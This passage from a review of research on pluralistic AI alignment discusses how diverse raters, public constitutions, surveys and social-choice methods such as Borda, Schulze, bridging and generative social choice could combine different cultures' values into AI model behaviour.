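The ranking of models changed with the people consulted. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. But these are some of the largest shifts, and random groups of 100 participants also disagreed about which of the top ten models was best, so chance may explain part of them. Rankings also depended on the subject of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not in ordinary conversation, while Claude 2 did the reverse. People in different regions raised somewhat different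 subjects, so a model's rank could differ between regions even if people's tastes did not.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a sample of participants choose one model for everybody. They took the model that the sample rated highest on average and checked how well it suited other people. In the American data, smaller samples were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. A sample of 100 men made a worse choice for the population than a representative sample of 100 people did.

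A sample of 100 white people served the population as a whole slightly better than a representative sample of the same size, but it served non-white people worse. This may be because a sample drawn only from the largest group identifies that group's favourite more reliably. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would see no reason to consult anyone else.

No model suited most people. Even the most popular one got the top rating only 45% of the time when shown with other models, usually three. A more representative sample can choose a better single model, but many people will still prefer a different one.

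### When all the answers are alike

A diverse group of raters can't teach a model much if the answers they compare all express the same values. Suppose a user writes about struggling with a loss, and raters see four secular replies. Religious and secular raters may both choose the kindest one. The two groups would then produce identical data, even though many religious raters would have preferred a reply that mentioned faith.

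In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested how common this problem is. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests in a local language and chose among four answers to each. One answer was a language model's default. The researchers selected the other three to cover a range of values, with one at each end and one in the middle.

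The main analysis used two dimensions that summarise much of the variation in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression (individual autonomy). In every country, people's choices centred on the balanced answers, but many people leaned towards each combination of values. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their scores leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people's scores were at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest model scores.

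That figure probably overstates the mismatch. If the two dimensions were equally common, each person's score on a dimension is based on only about seven choices, so someone who chose at random could easily appear traditional or secular. An AI judge also scored the models' answers, and it was right on 80% to 91% of the answers whose values the researchers knew.

The lack of variety in the models' answers is clearer. The table shows how often a set of four answers from one model contained at least one of each kind:

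| | Traditional answer | Survival answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four separate answers | 15% | 30% |
| One request for four answers with diverse values | 60% | 53% |

Asking the models for variety increased it, while making their output more random did not reliably do so. Zhang and colleagues then tried to train models towards each end of the two dimensions. Four standard methods worked poorly with the answers in PRISM, even though those came from 21 models, and all four worked much better with deliberately varied answers.

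These tests show what a model can learn from a set of answers, not how much a more diverse group of raters would change it. But they suggest that earlier studies may have underestimated the effect of diverse raters by giving them answers that were too similar. To help fix this, the researchers released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons of varied answers from the same five countries.

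### Training on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on different groups' ratings. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers that a model without safety training gave to prompts about gender. They then used an equal number of ratings from each group to train seven existing models.

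| Groups compared | What the researchers measured | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal raters against conservative raters | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
| White raters against Black raters | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |
| Female raters against male raters | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |

On a scale from 0 to 100, these differences would be between 3.5 and 5 points. They appeared only in the trait that the raters had judged. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were not measurably more or less emotionally aware.

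In each comparison, the model trained on ratings from the more critical group scored better. Women had rated the original answers as more toxic than men did, and liberal and White raters had found them less emotionally aware. But the scores came from another AI model, GPT-4o mini. If conservatives have a different idea of emotional awareness, a model trained on their ratings could suit them better and still score lower. GPT-4o mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the experts' standard may not be right for every group.

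These are composition effects, because the raters worked alone. They are not effects of diversity, because each comparison is between two uniform groups. Opinions still varied within each group. Agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also did not train separate models on American and German ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how much nationality matters.

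In another test, Ali and colleagues kept the raters the same and changed how they handled disagreement:

| Method | Change in toxicity after training |
| --- | --- |
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

For toxicity, the choice of method mattered more than the choice between women's and men's ratings. The difference between keeping every rating and using the majority's is 0.084, more than twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

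The amount of data may explain part of this. Raters disagreed about 85% of the 1,761 answers, so requiring full agreement would leave only about 260. But averaging leaves a single rating for each answer and still did almost as well as keeping every rating. That fits the argument that majority labels discard useful information about how opinion divides.

### A constitution written by the public

Members of the public can help write a model's rules instead of rating its answers. In Constitutional AI, a method developed at the AI company Anthropic, a language model compares answers according to a written list of principles called a constitution. The developer then uses those comparisons in training. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested a version in which the public supplied the principles.

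In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 American adults proposed statements about how an AI model should behave and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. The organisers removed duplicate, irrelevant and offensive statements, which left 275.

To choose among these, the organisers used software to sort participants into two groups that voted alike. They then multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a statement. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and two statements each have the support of 90% of all participants:

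| | Larger group | Smaller group | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First statement | 100% | 70% | 0.70 |
| Second statement | 90% | 90% | 0.81 |

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution, so only the second would have qualified. The organisers set this cut-off by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

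*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the project as a step towards more democratic AI but points out that it still involves a kind of majority rule. The rule is stricter than a simple majority, since a statement needs at least 72% agreement in both groups. But it protects only groups that the software detects. A culture that makes up 3% of participants would be counted within one of the two larger groups, and its members could unanimously reject a principle without keeping it out.

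About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for disabled people, and more often described what a model should do rather than what it should avoid. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions:

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
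| Language understanding | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, relative to an existing Claude model | 6 (±9) | 8 (±9) |

The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, especially disability. In conversation, it was more willing to answer some contested factual questions. When asked whether the Moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer. The public's version matched the opinions of every political group slightly less well, probably because it more often declined to give political opinions. Neither constitution moved the model towards the political left or right.

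Human raters also compared how harmful the two models were. The models' scores differed by 22 points, which was only just statistically significant. The paper calls the score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better. Either way, the gap means the higher-scoring model would win only about 53% of comparisons.

Changing about half the ideas in a constitution therefore changed some behaviour and left much of it the same. It is hard to say how much of the change came from consulting a diverse public, because the experiment compared the public's principles with a company's rather than with another public's, and the two lists came from different procedures. The participants mostly agreed with each other, so a second sample of Americans would probably have written something similar.

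The project also did not ask people how to weigh conflicting principles, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge left the trade-offs to the model. Two cultures could both want answers to be honest and respectful but disagree about which matters more, and a list of popular principles would not show that disagreement. The researchers also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely such models follow particular principles.

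### What OpenAI did with its survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. The company wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked four answers to each of several prompts that OpenAI had chosen, without reading the Spec. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

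People agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80% of the time. This may overstate their agreement with the Spec, because OpenAI had previously trained the model on data related to human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the document. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI vendor, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted the models to be allowed to write erotica for adults and more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI adopted neither change.

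OpenAI argued that it should keep the final decision because participants ranked answers to one prompt at a time. Their rankings therefore could not show whether a permissive rule would enable large-scale political manipulation, or whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. These concerns are reasonable, but a company that alone decides when they apply can also use them to reject whatever it dislikes.

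The later history of the erotica proposal shows how much depended on the company. In October 2025, less than two months after publishing the survey, OpenAI said it would allow erotic content in ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision by saying that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The change matched what many participants had asked for, but the survey may not have caused it.

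The survey provides little information about cultural diversity because OpenAI focused on preferences shared across the whole group. The company acknowledged that disagreements between participants can reveal cultural divides where no single default would satisfy everyone, but left these disagreements for future research.

Some of that disagreement is visible in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset that OpenAI researchers released in January 2026. It contains criteria that the participants wrote or rated for each prompt. The full set includes conflicting criteria, while the core set has up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full set includes a request for relevant Islamic context and another for no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, but the core set omits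 both.

In another prompt, a parent asked for help explaining "our beliefs on being gay" to their child. The core criteria included both a neutral tone and an affirmation that same-sex relationships are morally equal to heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional beliefs would be unlikely to consider that answer neutral. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core criteria often reflect the dominant views among participants.

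They also tested whether the criteria predicted the choices of 297 new participants from 31 countries. The answer that scored higher on the criteria won a little over 60% of the time, about the same as for people from the original survey. This suggests that consulting the new group would have led to similar scores. But each person compared an answer that the first group had liked with two rewrites of it, so the options may have been too alike to reveal cultural differences.

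Hitzig and colleagues describe the dataset as a tool for research and diagnosis, and say that the criteria represent participants' views rather than OpenAI's. More recently, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company is investing in public feedback, which is a weaker commitment than agreeing to follow it. In Collective Constitutional AI, the votes affected the model more directly, because a fixed rule turned them into principles and the researchers trained a model on those principles. But it was a research model, and the experiment did not require Anthropic to use those principles in its products.

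### The people nobody asked

Most of these projects reached people who were online and could read English. PRISM's participants all spoke English and worked through the same online platform. Kirk and colleagues recruited separately in 33 countries to prevent Europeans and North Americans from dominating the rest of the sample, but acknowledge that the sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated. OpenAI's participants could explain their choices in their own language but had to read the answers in English. An English-speaking office worker in Nairobi may have more in common with one in Chicago than with a farmer who speaks only Swahili, so such samples could make countries look more alike than they are.

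Collective Constitutional AI excluded Americans who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends. The organisers explain that a pilot without this filter produced poor data, even after they tried to teach people about the subject. They recommend more education and time for discussion for communities with little experience of AI. That seems fairer than excluding people, though it gives the organisers more influence over what participants think.

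Organisers also influence the result by choosing what to ask. The constitution project began with 21 sample statements, seven of which came directly from Anthropic's principles. Huang and colleagues argue that these probably made little difference among 275 statements, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. OpenAI's participants had less freedom because the company chose all the prompts, which it lists as a limitation.

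The widest consultation is the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues. The organization's *Democracy and AI* reports that six rounds in 2025 involved more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries, with AI-led translation and discussion. It found broad support for transparency and for limits on automated decisions, along with differences between regions and cultures. It also found that 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives.

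A single round of the Collective Intelligence Project's survey can reveal broad patterns across the world, but not what people in individual countries such as Kenya or New Zealand think. One round surveyed 1,000 people from about 70 countries, an average of 14 per country. If opinion in a country is evenly split, a random sample of 14 could easily show anything from 24% to 76% in favour.

The organisation says several governments, the British and American AI safety institutes, and companies including Meta and Cohere have used its findings. It also turns public priorities into tests for AI models, and says these tests have influenced how developers adjust and release their models. But it does not identify a model that changed as a result, or compare any model's behaviour before and after.

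One of its projects suggests that consulting a more diverse public can help even when nobody's values are being combined. Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, it worked with local organisations to test how AI models answered practical questions about voting. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the question included local details. A developer could fix this problem without deciding whose values should prevail, but might never have noticed it without asking people in Sri Lanka.

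## Should an AI system give one collective answer?

An AI system doesn't have to give everyone the same answer if each person's answer affects only that person. But somebody still has to decide which answers are acceptable and what the system does by default. Some decisions, such as safety rules, must be the same for everyone, so the only choice is how to combine people's values.

### Three alternatives to a single answer

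Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people who hold different values, instead of assuming one set. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms. An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public considers acceptable at a given time. A steerable model answers from whatever perspective someone specifies. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

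Suppose a user asks whether unhappily married parents should stay together for the children. The possible answers are that they should separate, that they should stay, and that it depends on how much they fight. Here is how 100 people rank them:

| People | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | Separate | Depends | Stay |
| 40 | Stay | Depends | Separate |
| 15 | Depends | Separate | Stay |

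"Depends" wins the Borda count with 115 points, against 105 for "separate" and 80 for "stay", although only 15 people rank it first. The four approaches would respond as follows:

| Approach | What the user reads |
| --- | --- |
| Single Borda-style answer | It depends |
| Overton | All three answers, with reasons for each |
| Steerable | "Stay" if the user asks for a traditional Catholic view, perhaps "separate" if they ask for a secular one |
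| Distributional | "Separate" 45% of the time, "stay" 40% and "depends" 15% |

The Overton response seems best here because the user is trying to make up their own mind, but it is hard to decide which answers count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues include an answer if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. But many people can believe something the evidence contradicts, so a model that lists every popular view may create a false balance. One remedy is to state how much support each answer has.

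Steering is more useful when the user already knows which perspective they want, for instance when writing a sermon. But it can reduce a group to a stereotype. Many Catholics have divorced, and a model told to sound Catholic may leave them out.

The distributional approach suits researchers who want to predict survey results, but it is a strange way to give advice, since two people with the same problem could get opposite answers by chance. It also repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Somebody also has to choose the population, and the percentages for Ireland would probably be quite different from those for the whole world.

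### Several reward models instead of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a small set of weighted reward models. The set is calibrated if, for any two answers, the models that score the first higher have a total weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. In the marriage example, three models, one for each ranking, with weights of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, would be perfectly calibrated.

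The researchers train the models one at a time. Suppose 70% of people prefer one answer to another. If the first model scores that answer higher, then used alone it predicts that everyone prefers it, which is 30 percentage points too high. The second model trains on errors like this one, which push it towards the other answer. The method then resets the weight given to each model, ideally to 0.7 and 0.3 in this case, and trains a third model on the errors that remain. It doesn't require information about who made each comparison or which culture they come from.

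On four public datasets, sets of two to four models matched the split of votes on new prompts better than any single model that picks a winner could. The gains levelled off at about six models. This baseline is fairly easy to beat, because a model that must pick a winner treats a 70–30 split as 100–0. An ordinary reward model can also predict the 70–30 split, although a language model trained on its scores may not reflect it. The test measures only how well the models predict votes, so it doesn't show whether people like the resulting answers.

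Matching every pair doesn't guarantee that the set matches people's first choices. Compare the original population with this one:

| People | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Separate | Depends | Stay |
| 40 | Stay | Separate | Depends |
| 55 | Depends | Separate | Stay |

Every pair of answers splits exactly as before. For example, 45 people still prefer "separate" to "depends". But only 5 people now rank "separate" first, down from 45. A method that uses only pairwise splits can't distinguish these populations, so a perfectly calibrated set could badly misrepresent what people most want. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that overcoming it would require asking people to rank several answers or pick the best of them.

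A developer can train a language model on each reward model and then use the resulting models in any of the three ways that Sorensen and colleagues describe. The system can show all the models' answers, use the model that best fits the user, or pick one at random according to the weights.

### A short list that represents everyone

The voting rules in earlier sections choose among existing options. In *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes new options and predicts how much each person would agree with them. The aim is a short list of statements that each represent an equal share of the population.

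With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. To find a statement that 20 people would all rate highly, the method scores each candidate by the lowest rating among the 20 people who rate it highest. It adds the top-scoring statement to the list, sets aside those 20 people, and repeats the process with the other 80.

If the language model performed its task perfectly, the list would have a guarantee similar to the one Equal Shares gives for budgets. If there were a possible statement that 20 people would all rate at 5 or higher, the method would have to match at least one of them to a statement that they rate at 5 or higher. A minority of 20% with a shared view would therefore get some representation, whatever the other 80% think.

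Fish and colleagues tried this on abortion policy with 100 US residents. Three of the five resulting statements supported abortion rights and one opposed them. The fifth expressed unease about abortion but supported making it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each one to maximize the average rating. Of the 100 raters, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

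But a much simpler method, which gave GPT-4o everyone's responses and asked for five statements, scored 78. For each method's list, the researchers also looked for groups whose members would all have been better represented by a statement from the other list. The largest such group had five people for the full method's list and nine for the simpler method's, both well short of the 20 needed to break the guarantee. So the main advantage of the full method may be its guarantee, which depends on how accurate the language model's predictions are.

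Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, prove a weaker guarantee that allows for errors by the language model. They also limit the list's total length and divide the words in proportion to how many people hold each view. If nine people in ten hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would make opinion look evenly divided. Under their rule, the majority's view gets nine-tenths of the words. This would help with false balance between opinions, but it would also give nine-tenths of the words to a false claim if nine people in ten believed it.

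Their system beat four simpler methods on all four datasets. On suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, its average rating was 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 for a single request to GPT-4o. But GPT-4o also produced these ratings, so the test doesn't show that the residents would have agreed.

### Voting on draft statements

A list of conflicting statements describes a group's opinions but does not settle its disagreements. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine looks for one statement that the whole group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it mostly on groups of about five people.

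Each person privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many group statements, and a reward model predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule and shows the group the leading drafts. People then rank those drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the group votes again.

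The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares drafts head to head. If the majorities form a cycle, it compares chains of majorities, each counted as only as strong as its smallest majority. In the earlier example of 23 people, A beats B with 12 votes. But B beats C with 13 and C beats A with 15, so B has a chain over A with a strength of 13, which is more than 12. B therefore ranks above A and wins. The method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

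In experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and a cash incentive, so this is weak evidence about professional mediators. In one set of groups, the share whose members were all on the same side of the question rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not move closer together, so the statements and criticisms seem to have caused the shift. This is an interaction effect, though the experiment did not compare culturally mixed groups with uniform ones.

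The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, the same as their average share of the group. This weight rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. People's own views still moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

The voting rule itself does little to protect minorities. Under the Schulze method, a draft that more than half the group ranks first always wins, even if everyone else ranks it last. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes a standard that would let minorities rule out the statements they most dislike. Roughly, 30% of the group could rule out the 30% of statements they like least.

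Critics doubt that a popular statement amounts to common ground. Flechtner argues that the ratings can't show whether people worked through their differences or the machine found wording that everyone could accept. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that aiming for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair summary without agreeing with all of it. That is reasonable if the group only wants to understand its members' views, but a group that has to act must still decide what to do after it agrees on how to describe the disagreement.

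Taking part also requires people to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives do this for them. But agents running on the same model tend to disagree less than people do, so a group of representatives might reach agreement too easily.

### Rewarding agreement across camps

Bridging methods favour options with support on both sides of a divide. Collective Constitutional AI used one such method, which multiplied the two groups' levels of agreement. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that adds context to posts, uses another. Its algorithm estimates from past ratings where each rater stands on the main line of disagreement, and gives less weight to support that those positions explain. If 900 people on one side find a note helpful and 100 on the other side don't, the note has 90% approval but probably won't appear.

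*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) includes bridging among the explicit methods of combining opinions. Explicit methods make it easier to see what kind of representation a system enforces. In the marriage example, a bridging rule, like the Borda count, would choose "depends" because neither large camp ranks it last.

A bridging rule can protect a minority from a hostile majority, but it can also block a minority's request for equal treatment. If the majority refuses the request, it fails because only one side supports it. A rule based on one main divide can also miss small cultures, as in Collective Constitutional AI.

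### When the answer has to be the same for everyone

Suppose 90% of users want an AI system to refuse requests for help with making a dangerous virus, and 10% don't. Steering would let the 10% put everybody at risk. A distributional model that refused 90% of the time would be little better, because a user who asked ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting help at least once. The developer has to choose one rule for everyone, even though users disagree.

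Public budgets are partly similar. Equal Shares can divide the money between groups, but the town still has to adopt one list of projects. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Each kidney can go to only one patient, so patients can't each have the rule they prefer. A 20-year process that included public consultation produced a new formula combining ten factors, which doctors and patient groups widely praised.

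Even a system that gives different answers to different users needs shared rules. Somebody has to decide which perspectives users may choose and what answer they get if they don't choose one. One option is a neutral answer, which is still a single collective answer. Halpern and colleagues suggest that on highly contested questions this is often safer than trying to mirror the population, though they warn that apparently neutral wording can hide a bias.

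### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. For example, a patient might prefer to hear good news today but still want doctors in general to tell the truth. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that a preference records which option someone chose but not why, so a choice driven by addiction looks the same as a considered one.

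This seems right as a criticism of training on quick comparisons between answers. But people from different cultures may also disagree about the standards. Some would want a medical assistant to tell a dying patient the truth, and others would want it to tell the family first. If negotiation fails, they will need a vote or some other way to decide, but they would at least be voting on a rule they had thought about instead of whichever answer they happened to like.

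In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling make the related argument that AI systems should follow principles that result from a fair process and can be justified to the people affected. On such a view, a thousand people's mild annoyance need not outweigh one person's serious claim, as it could if a developer simply added up preferences. But people also disagree about which processes are fair and who should take part in them.

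Some questions arguably shouldn't go to a vote. If most users wanted an AI system to refuse to help a religious minority write its prayers, the natural response is that their preference shouldn't count. Sen's paradox shows that protecting even a very limited right of this kind can mean rejecting an option that everyone prefers. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) also argues that pluralism needs limits, and that a system shouldn't act on every preference people express. But cultures disagree about the limits too, such as whether people have a right to leave their religion. One solution is to make the list of rights much harder to change than other rules, as many constitutions do. That protects minorities from ordinary majorities, but it also gives great power to whoever writes the first list.

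### Does personalisation entrench people's views?

Users who get answers that fit their existing values may rarely meet an opposing argument. Halpern and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey that personalisation could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. In the Colorado experiment, discussion among like-minded people made them more extreme, which gives some reason to worry, though talking to a chatbot differs from talking to neighbours.

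A developer can limit the risk by offering a few broad perspectives instead of a separate one for each user, which is partly why Halpern and colleagues kept their sets of reward models small. The developer could also let users adjust the model's tone or ask for recipes that follow their religion's rules, but show them the full range of views on contested political questions. Some users would find that patronising, and reasonably so if they had asked for a single perspective.

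### Minorities within a culture

Steering a model towards a user's culture can leave out the views of people who disagree with the majority in that culture. Suppose 80% of a traditional community thinks that unhappy couples should stay together, and a woman from that community asks whether to leave her husband. A model that answers from her community's perspective will probably tell her to stay, but she may belong to the other 20%, and she has more at stake than any of her neighbours. Separate agreements for groups of countries have the same problem, because each agreement can hide disagreement within the group.

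Steering an AI system by a user's stated values instead of their nationality or religion would help. Reward models that don't rely on fixed groups may help too, since people who match on every recorded characteristic can still disagree sharply.

*Living constitutions* (2026) suggests that the written rules guiding AI models include a main version and one or more minority versions, with equal standing, on each disputed point. A developer could use a minority version where it fits the setting. The same body would draft all the versions, because minority versions written by somebody else would tend to be worse. The record would show if one group's position kept ending up as the minority version, which would mean something was wrong with the process.

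The proposal depends on people being able to say what they think. If the woman in the example can't safely disagree with her community in public, nobody will write down her version.
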